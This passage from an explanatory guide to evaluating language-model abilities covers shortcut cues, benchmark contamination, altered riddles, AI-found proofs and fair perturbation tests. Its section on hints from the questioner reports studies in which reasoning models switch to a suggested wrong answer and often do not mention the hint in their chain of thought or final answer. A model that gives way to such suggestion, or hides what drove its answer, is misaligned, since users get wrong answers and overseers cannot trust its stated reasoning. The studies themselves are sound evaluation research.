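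BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, needed further training for each task. After training on 1,210 of these arguments, it scored 77 percent in the best of 20 runs, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were surprised, because the arguments seemed to require knowledge about the world that BERT had no obvious way to get.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue. In 64 percent of the questions, it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was right 61 percent of the time. Picking that warrant and guessing on the other questions would score only about 57 percent, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. But there were many weaker cues, and BERT could combine them. When they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71 percent.

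The paper accounts for the missing six points by adding the four points BERT gained from seeing the reason to the two it gained from seeing the claim. This sum is unreliable because it uses only the best runs. In the median run, showing BERT the reason as well as the warrants lowered its score.

In their other experiment, which doesn't need the sum, they gave each question a twin with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became the right one. The twin of the Google question claims that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, with the same reason and the same two warrants. Every word in the warrants then appears equally often in right and wrong answers. A system that looks only at the warrants will pick the same one both times and get one of the two questions right. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, and its average was 50.

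Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is fair for the networks they trained, but those networks learned from questions in which the cues worked. The experiment doesn't show what BERT could have learned from questions without useful cues.

### Reversing the cue

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested their suspicion that inference models answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. The MultiNLI training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted this word-overlap rule and only 261 that broke it, so training would rarely have penalized a model for using it.

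They generated 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis used only words from the premise. The rule gave the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor." They also tested two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit within it.

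BERT had scored 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the new pairs, it was right at least 95 percent of the time when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT scored 16 percent for general overlap, 4 percent for unbroken stretches and 16 percent for grammatical units. Guessing would have given 50 percent. A score this far below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because a system that was guessing would not be wrong so consistently. Hans's 14 taps for 3 plus 4 were informative for the same reason.

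The sentences were also hard for people. Online workers averaged 76 percent, and three linguists averaged 97. But the workers did about equally well whether the rule worked (75 percent) or failed (77 percent), so their mistakes had a different cause.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, and BERT became nearly perfect on the new pairs. It might have memorized the sentence patterns, so they repeated the training with some patterns left out. BERT went from 0 to 100 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped, although it had not trained on that pattern. But it fell from 100 percent to 0 on passive sentences where the right answer was "entailment", probably because the passives in its new training data all had the opposite answer. On another team's sentences about comparisons, where overlap was again misleading, accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent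 for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. BERT's original failure therefore came largely from its training data, so a verdict should be about the trained model rather than every network of that type.

| Study | System | Score where the cue helps | Score where it does not | Guessing on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | Best of three inference models, SNLI | 93% | 73% | about 33% |
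| Niven and Kao | BERT, best run | 77% | 53% | 50% |
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT, ordinary test, then rule-breaking pairs | 84% | 16%, 4% and 16% | 50% |

Some scores in the table are stronger evidence than others. Gururangan and colleagues only sorted existing questions, while the other two teams built questions that any model relying on the cues would get wrong.

### Nineteen benchmarks and forty-four models

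These early models had trained on examples that came from the same source as the test and contained the same cues. Later language models usually answer a benchmark's questions without that training, so it is less obvious how they would pick up the cues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including causal reasoning, moral judgment, metaphor and law. They then examined the answers of 44 language models from 11 developers, most of them from the generations of GPT-4 and Llama 2 or earlier.

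Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for cues using logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. The features were mostly counts of single words and pairs of neighboring words, though one version used measures of readability and vocabulary instead. For each benchmark, they trained classifiers on one part of the questions, chose the best on a second part and scored it on a third. A classifier like this cannot reason about causes or morals, so any accuracy above chance must come from surface features.

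Accuracy is hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of options. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier gets from chance toward a perfect score:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Guessing is right 50 percent of the time on a balanced two-way choice. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning that it achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. With four equally common answers, the same 80 percent gives a kappa of 0.73. If 80 percent of the right answers are "yes", a classifier that always answers "yes" is also right 80 percent of the time, but its kappa is 0.

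On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, the best classifier had a kappa above 0.2, the level at which Pacchiardi and colleagues count agreement as detectable. This threshold is low, equal to 60 percent correct on a balanced two-way choice. Most of the nine had fair to moderate kappas, but classifiers exceeded 0.6 on a benchmark about corporate lobbying and on one about spatial inference. Language models did about as well on the unpredictable benchmarks as on the predictable ones, so the predictable ones were not simply easier.

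Pacchiardi and colleagues then split each benchmark's test questions by whether the classifier had answered them correctly, and compared the language models' scores on the two sets. On the nine predictable benchmarks, many models did better on the questions the classifier got right. The advantage was small and appeared mainly in models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

After correction for the number of tests, statistical tests for each developer gave p-values of about 0.06 for Meta and OpenAI and 0.09 for Mistral AI and the company Writer. A p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if there were no real advantage. Pacchiardi and colleagues called these four results moderate evidence, but none is below the usual threshold of 0.05. For the other seven developers, the evidence was weak or absent.

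They call their own findings on reliance inconclusive, mainly because they didn't change any cues. The questions that word counts can predict may happen to be easier, in which case a model with the real ability would also do better on them. Some models also showed large differences on benchmarks that the classifiers could barely predict, which suggests part of the pattern is noise.

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the predictable questions are easier, because only some developers' models did better on them. This argument is weak because the test was less sensitive for some developers than for others. It covered 18 OpenAI models, each on at least a dozen benchmarks, but many other developers had only two models tested on five benchmarks. Their models could have had the same advantage on predictable questions without the test detecting it.

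A null result also wouldn't rule out that a model uses cues, since word counts capture only one kind. The study showed that several benchmarks have cues that give away many answers, but not whether the 44 models used them. For the lobbying benchmark, an evaluator could find out by rewriting the questions so that the telltale words occur equally often with each answer, then testing the same models again.

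### Cues in the answer options

The order of the options can also affect a score. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2024) moved the right answer to the first or last position in four benchmarks and tested four models from about 2023. Every model scored higher when the right answer came first and lower when it came last. Alpaca, the weakest, scored 48 percent on questions about social situations in their original order, 57 percent with the right answer first and 30 percent with it last. For Llama 2, the strongest, the corresponding scores on a science benchmark were 61, 65 and 55 percent.

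Ranaldi and Zanzotto took this as a sign that the models were choosing by shallow rules rather than reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Llama 2, which still scored 55 percent on four-option questions in the worst arrangement. A preference for the first option inflates a benchmark score only if right answers tend to come first. If right answers are spread evenly across positions, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

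Partial-input tests need more care with language models than with simple classifiers. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the method by showing a model the answer options without the question. A model that does much better than chance may be exploiting a cue, but a strong model might also work out what the question was, which a word-counting classifier cannot do. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

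In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56 percent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. To learn how the models did this, Balepur and colleagues classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of them. Some of the reasoning used shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but these were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The models often recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When they tried to guess the question on ARC, the guess matched the real question's meaning in 83 percent of cases where they answered correctly and 9 percent where they answered wrongly.

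This evidence depends on written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues treat it as only "soft evidence", and they could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before. The one question they repaired gives clearer evidence. It asked which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

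*BenchMarker* applies this distinction by flagging a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. This is a sensible way to find bad questions. But a high score without the question is weak evidence of what a model does when it can read the question, so an evaluator needs to compare the two conditions. On ARC, the models did far better with the question than without it.

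### Hints from the questioner

Users often give a language model cues themselves. A student who asks "The answer is 56, right?" and gets a yes has learned little about whether the model can multiply. Researchers study this by adding a suggested answer to a question and checking whether the model switches to it. Several recent experiments concern reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

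Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D." The cues made reasoning models switch to the suggested answer in about 10 to 30 percent of cases, although some models resisted particular cues. Models changed answers for unrelated reasons in 1 to 5 percent of cases, so the cues caused most switches.

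Chua and Evans also checked whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. When the cue was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought described that influence in 59 percent of the switched answers, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with one of six hints toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, or an answer supposedly stolen from the answer key. The hints changed 20 to 45 percent of answers to the suggested one, depending on the model.

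Across all models, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, ranging from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79 percent for the stolen answer but only 36 percent for the claim about the model's own earlier answer. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will often miss it.

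These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young's main judge, another language model, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It gave 70 percent overall and 54 percent for professors' opinions. A second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, gave 83 and 97 percent. Young measured 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for the same model and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgment.

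A chain of thought can also reflect a hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that justified the hinted answer by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. In a dispute about ability, the safest approach is to compare the model's answers with and without the hint, whatever it writes about the hint.

Young's models answered between 68 and 91 percent of the questions correctly without a hint, so these experiments don't show that the models lacked the knowledge being tested. A model can follow a wrong hint even when it has the ability to answer correctly. Correct hints can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

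In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues test the effect of correct hints. They call a success a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. In one experiment, they put a professor's correct answer in front of hard math problems. In another, they trained small models on problems whose index number was the answer. The models learned to use the number, and their scores fell when it was missing or misleading.

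Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect shortcuts without repeating the question. They measured how strongly a model favored one answer at successive points in its reasoning, and found that it tended to settle on an answer early when it was using a shortcut. For one small model given the professor's answer, this method ranked a shortcut above a genuine solution about 78 percent of the time in math and 64 percent in questions about code, compared with 50 percent by chance. The method may be useful for monitoring, but it cannot replace asking the question again without the hint.

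Asking again only once without the hint is also unreliable. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a certain problem half the time. About half of its successes with the hint would then be followed by a failure without it, and the rule would count them as shortcuts. Running each version many times and comparing the success rates avoids this. Even then, a success rate that depends on a cue does not prove that the cue supplied the answers.

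### Cues that trigger an ability

A cue can also prompt a model to use an ability it already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) reports a case of this in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that makes them assistants. Half of the correct math answers from one base model, Olmo-3-7B, began with a period and two line breaks, compared with only 14 percent of its wrong answers.

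This was only a correlation, so they made every response start with the same two tokens, the period with its line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the model continue. On a benchmark of 500 math problems, Olmo's accuracy rose from 42 to 78 percent. A version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75 percent. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent, about the same as the version of that model trained with reinforcement learning.

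The openings led to longer responses, but the added length doesn't seem to explain the gain. Some other openings made Olmo write about twice as much, yet it was less accurate than with no fixed opening. The "Okay" opening also kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same length, for cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

The effect came from the training data, where "Okay" began 83 percent of the artificially generated examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo from an intermediate stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout the data for that stage. Accuracy when a response started with "Chicken" rose from 2.4 percent with the unedited data to 37.2 percent. "Okay" still worked about as well, probably because the model had learned that association earlier. When they also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, the model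 responded to "Okay" by writing a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

"Okay" is the same for every problem, so it gives a model no information about whether the answer is 7 or 14. The professor's opinion does give that information, as the questioner's movements did for Hans. "Okay" therefore triggers whatever process produces the answers and does not replace it. That process could still be recall of solutions, so recall needs a separate test.

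Zhang and colleagues' rule for hints would get this case wrong. It would count many of Olmo's correct answers as shortcuts because they disappear without the opening. Harding and Sharadin's check for the model told to say 57 can distinguish the two kinds of cue by keeping the cue, changing the numbers in the problem, and seeing whether the answers change with them.

Some cues help a model show an ability and also give away part of the answer. If a hint suggests factoring an equation, the model still has to do the factoring, but the hint supplies a step it might not have found. This matters if the claim is that the model can choose a method, but not if the claim is only that it can carry one out. A fixed opening supplies no such step, so Olmo's 78 percent is fair evidence of what it can do when its response starts that way, and its 42 percent without the opening understates its ability.

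## Check whether the answer was remembered

Removing every cue from a question doesn't help if the model was trained on the question and its answer. Language models train on enormous collections of text from the web, where the questions from popular benchmarks are public and the answers often are too. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer correctly because it memorized the answers.

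### Copies, variants and similar problems

Suppose a test asks at what price Lee should sell six shares that he bought for $40 each if he wants to make $24. The answer is $44. A model could get this answer from its training data in three ways:

1. The data contain this exact question, and the model repeats the answer.
2. The data contain a close variant, perhaps with Ann in place of Lee, and the model repeats the answer to that.
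3. The data contain neither, but they do contain many other questions about profit, and the model puts an answer together from those.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls putting an answer together from similar material "approximate retrieval". In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell lists it separately from contamination, as something a model can do without the more general ability a benchmark is meant to assess. In the problem about Lee's shares, approximate retrieval is hard to tell from that ability. A model that has learned from other questions to divide the profit by the number of shares and add the result to the price has learned how to solve such problems. A critic who calls this mere retrieval has to expect the model to fail on some problems that a person with the ability would solve.

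| Source of the answer | Direct evidence in the training data | Evidence in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The question itself | The model can complete the question word for word, or does worse on new questions that are equally hard |
| Close variant | A near match | The model gives the old answer after the facts have changed |
| Approximate retrieval | Many similar problems | Scores fall as problems become less like common ones, although people find them no harder |

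Direct evidence is rare because, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, developers usually keep their training data secret. Many developers search the data for benchmark questions, typically by looking for long runs of shared words, and delete what they find. This can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on the model's answers.

### A newly written twin of a benchmark

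GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and it became the standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a matching test called GSM1k to find out how much of the models' success on GSM8k came from memory.

People wrote the new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped 170 of those so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because larger numbers are harder for models.

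The comparison works only if the two tests are equally difficult. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, the new test, they picked out the new problem 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was slightly easier if anything. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, before GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both, but they solve so few problems that a difference would barely show.

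The team finished testing in July 2024. Scores were up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap. With about 1,200 questions in each test, a model that is right 80 percent of the time on both will have a gap of more than 3 points about one time in twenty by luck. A gap of a point or two in a single model therefore means little, but luck is a poor explanation when many models in one family have gaps in the same direction.

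Even models with large gaps between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right. This is evidence that its GSM8k score overstates its ability, and also that it does more than repeat answers.

A gap also doesn't show why the model did better on the old questions. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, yet it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that information about the solutions leaked through the separate model used to grade its reasoning during training. Developers can also inflate a score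 without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

Llemma, a mathematics model, is one of the few cases with direct evidence of whether test questions were in the training data, because its developers released that data. They found a very small number of GSM8k questions in it, yet Llemma scored almost as well on new, similar questions as on GSM8k. Finding a question in the training data shows that the model could have remembered the answer, but the evaluator still has to show that it did.

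The strongest models may have had no gap because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because they could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. A model that solves 95 percent of new problems also has at most 5 points to gain from memory, so the lack of a gap is poor evidence that its training data were clean. Whether the data were clean hardly matters for a claim about ability, because the evidence for that claim is the score on the new problems.

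Developers were already reporting scores above 95 percent on GSM8k by June 2024, so a test for today's best models needs harder questions. The GSM1k team planned to keep its test private until three unrelated open models reached 95 percent on it, or until June 2025 at the latest, because they expected grade-school problems to be too easy by then to separate new models.

### Later dates, private sets and generated problems

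Writing a matched test by hand is slow. A faster option is to use questions first published after the model's training ended, such as this year's mathematics olympiad problems. The evaluator has to know when the model was last trained, including any later updates, and make sure it can't search the web. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes contamination as likely even with fresh olympiad questions, and notes that the supply is limited. A new contest problem may also closely resemble an old one.

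Another option is to keep the questions secret. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Its creator, François Chollet, published 800 of the 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 back. In 2024, a contest offered $600,000 for a program that could solve at least 84 percent of a private set, but no entry did. Soon afterward, according to Mitchell, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.5 percent of another 100 unpublished puzzles, at an estimated nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

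Chollet called that second set "semi-private". To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's computers, and after that their secrecy depends on the company. The GSM1k team faced the same problem and held back a few extra questions in case the others leaked. Still, recall of the answers is a poor explanation of o3's score. The result doesn't show whether o3 used cues, or how much practice on the published puzzles helped.

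A program can also generate new problems whenever someone runs the test. Srivastava and colleagues did this for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku. They state that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if the training data contained 10¹² of those, a newly generated problem would have at most a one in a thousand chance of being among them. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 percent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 27 percent, so exact recall can have contributed almost nothing to either score.

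The argument has two weak points. First, for the task of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the paper elsewhere gives a figure of only about 10¹² problems, too few for the one-in-a-thousand guarantee. Second, a large number of problems protects a test against exact copies but much less against close variants, and many of the generated problems differ only in their labels. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, naming the pegs with different letters of the alphabet multiplies the number of problems by 15,600, but someone who had memorized one solution could use it for all of these versions by swapping the letters.

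### The surgeon riddle

To test whether a model is recalling an answer, an evaluator can change the facts of a famous puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. The surgeon who is about to operate says, "This boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, although the surgeon could also be a second father.

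Grzankowski and colleagues describe how people altered the riddle so that the boy's mother died in the crash, or so that the text stressed that the surgeon was a man. Language models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. One commentator took such failures to show that AI was "still at the point of pure regurgitation."

The altered riddle works like McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs, because a system that relies on the famous version should give one particular wrong answer. A model that reasoned badly about the new text might give many different answers, but it would be unlikely to answer that a male surgeon is somebody's mother. A correct answer to the original riddle is therefore no evidence that the model can set aside an assumption about surgeons, since the model gives the same answer when there is no assumption to set aside.

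An evaluator could separately test whether the model can reason about family relationships by putting similar facts into an unfamiliar story. In one such story, a male judge withdraws from a trial because the defendant is his child, and the defendant's mother died years ago. A model that identifies the judge as the father, but calls the male surgeon a mother, has the ability but fails to use it when the story resembles a famous riddle. If the model fails on both stories, there is much more reason to doubt that it has the ability.

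Grzankowski and colleagues reply to the commentator that people make similar mistakes, such as answering "two" to the question about Moses and the ark. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion, and early or smaller language models often made it too. In both the ark question and the riddle, the wording is familiar enough to bring up a learned answer before the person or model has checked the details. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable than models to the surgeon riddle.

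The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who concludes that models cannot reason at all, because nobody concludes that about people who fall for the Moses question. The original riddle still isn't evidence of reasoning, since anyone making the comparison accepts that the answer came from association. The comparison also needs checking. Someone who falls for the Moses question can usually say who built the ark when asked directly. An evaluator can likewise ask the model who died in the crash and whether the surgeon is a man, then ask the riddle again. If the model gets the facts right and now answers correctly, its mistake was much like the human one.

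The published examples of the surgeon mistake are from 2024 and 2025 and don't include error rates, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Repeating them wouldn't be enough, because people have posted the altered riddles and their right answers online, and a newer model may have learned those too. The evaluator should make new changes to several well-known puzzles, mix them with the originals, and run each version many times. Including the originals would show whether a model has learned to expect a trick, since it might then get them wrong.

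### How new a problem has to be

Changing the names and numbers in a question is enough to rule out an exact copy, and tests such as GSM-Symbolic do this automatically. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the changed question may still be so close to one in the training data that it reasonably counts as contaminated. They call how much novelty is needed "a murky theoretical question", and say that anyone who rejects an ability because of contamination should ideally have an answer.

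People would fail a standard that counted a success only if the training data contained nothing similar. A child learns long division from worked examples and then solves very similar problems, and nobody denies that she can divide. Grzankowski and colleagues add that earlier exposure and familiar wording strongly affect how people do on cognitive tests, and that even human creativity draws heavily on imitating and rearranging earlier work. Srivastava and colleagues treat learning a strategy from similar problems as the genuine learning that their benchmark is designed to measure.

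The same score on a set of word problems can be weaker evidence of generalization for a model than for a child. A child who has seen thirty examples and solves a new kind of problem has probably generalized a long way, but a model may have read millions of word problems, including a close variant of every question on the test.

How new the problems must be depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can multiply six-digit numbers, new numbers are enough, because the model is supposed to know the method already. If the claim is that a model can find methods for itself, the evaluator needs problems that no known method solves. For claims between these extremes, the evaluator can vary how much the problems differ from common material while keeping them equally hard for people.

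Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. In a typical one, the solver must change *pqrs* in the way that *abc* changes to *abd*. They then gave solvers an alphabet with some letters reordered, or one made of symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. We would expect this drop if the models relied on approximate retrieval, since almost all text uses the ordinary alphabet. But keeping track of a strange alphabet is also extra work, which could hurt even a model that understands the analogy.

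Results like this give "approximate retrieval" a meaning. A critic who uses the term should predict roughly how much a problem can differ from familiar ones before the model fails. If the model succeeds well beyond that point, and the critic replies that retrieval must reach further than expected, the critic is using the term as another name for the ability.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. These are the most novel test questions available, because nobody had an answer that could have been in the training data.

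One of them was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so its average concentration over time is much lower than its peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the conjecture in every dimension. The model had produced the proof on October 18. A day later, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

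This rules out recall of the answer. The closest match in the training data would have been the two-dimensional proof, and repeating that would not have settled the other dimensions. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the model's proof uses a new auxiliary equation.

A machine-checked proof also answers the worry that the argument only looks right. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement people care about. In an earlier OpenAI release, on October 6, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a count from the Xena project's blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon. For an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary,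 and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. For another result in that release, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, the Lean statement is easy to check because it is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. People also dispute whether a text that no person has read should be called a "proof", but that has no bearing on whether the model remembered it.

Approximate retrieval in a broad sense is harder to rule out. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Wood says that experts found very similar ideas in the literature that an AI-written proof had not credited. A human author who knew the earlier work and didn't credit it would be guilty of serious misconduct, but the omission is much weaker as an objection to the ability. Mathematicians constantly build proofs out of existing ideas, and if those ideas had been enough,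 one of the people who knew them could have finished the proof.

### Search, guidance and range

Someone selected a published proof because it succeeded, so what it shows about ability depends partly on how many other attempts failed. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of working, a system that makes a thousand attempts will succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time, and a proof checker can then pick out a valid proof. Such a system can solve the problem, but a user who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. Search can't explain the whole success, though, because random text would almost never contain a valid proof of a hard theorem. Even a one-in-a-thousand success rate requires a great deal of mathematical ability.

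OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October 6 release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so these results probably didn't depend on the huge teams of AI agents used for some others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63 percent of those as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not succeeding mainly by finding exceptions to general claims.

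Outsiders know less about what people contributed. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of the model's attempts. The missing prompts matter because a prompt can supply the decisive idea. Developers sometimes say that a model did not have certain kinds of help. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics, equipped to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem in particular.

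The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it after working with the company's model Claude, and published 17 million lines of Lean. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the usual procedure in such work, in which a mathematician frames the question and steers while many attempts run in parallel, with some agents supervising others. Success under those conditions supports a claim about the mathematician and the agents working together. To credit the model alone, an evaluator would have to run it again without the mathematician's guidance.

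Repeating a result with other models can help separate these contributions. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, also proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. This suggests that elaborate software around the model was unnecessary, and that the main human contribution was to ask the question. But people chose that question knowing that an AI had already solved it, so the later attempts don't show how often a model would succeed on a problem whose difficulty nobody knows. Someone also needs to check that the models hadn't seen the first proof in training or through a web search.

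Finding out how far the ability extends takes separate tests. A proof of local smoothing shows that a system can find at least one long, original argument in the branch of mathematics that studies waves. That is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. But it does little to show that the same model will notice a changed fact in a riddle, where no proof checker rejects its first answer.

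## Change the problem and keep the skill the same

A model that relies on a cue or a remembered answer should fail on some versions of a problem, but the evaluator often doesn't know which cue or answer to look for. The evaluator can still test the model by perturbing the problem, which means changing anything that shouldn't matter to someone with the ability. Many things besides a missing ability can lower a score, so the change has to be fair.

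### What makes a change fair

A fair perturbation meets four conditions:

1. The changed problem still has a right answer, and the answer key gives it.
2. The changed problem is no harder than the original.
3. People who have the ability do about as well on both versions.
4. The drop in the model's score is larger than chance would produce.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. In a problem about sharing 24 cookies among 6 children, changing the 6 to a 7 leaves no whole-number answer. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model rewrite 100 grade-school math problems in several ways, then ran automatic checks, such as whether a reworded problem kept its numbers and meaning. Of the 5,673 new versions, 1,200 failed. Language models also did much of the checking, so some bad versions may have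 passed.

When a changed problem is harder, the arithmetic is often the reason. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 97 percent of the time will complete three steps correctly about 91 percent of the time, but six steps only about 83 percent. Adding steps lowers the score even if the model understands the problem perfectly.

The evaluator's opinion that a change is trivial isn't enough, because the evaluator already knows what to ignore. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by also testing people on their sentence pairs.

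### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error measures how far such a score typically strays from the model's long-run average:

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. Even if the model doesn't change, its score on another 100 questions of the same kind will be more than 7 points from its long-run average about one time in twenty.

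When an evaluator compares two versions of a test, both scores are uncertain. With 100 unrelated questions in each version, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so luck could reasonably explain any drop much smaller than 10 points.

Using the same problems in both versions helps because only the problems whose result changes matter. Suppose ten right answers become wrong and five wrong answers become right, so the score falls by 5 points. If the change had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30 percent of the time. If five right answers become wrong and no wrong answers become right, the score also falls by 5 points, but a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 6 percent of the time.

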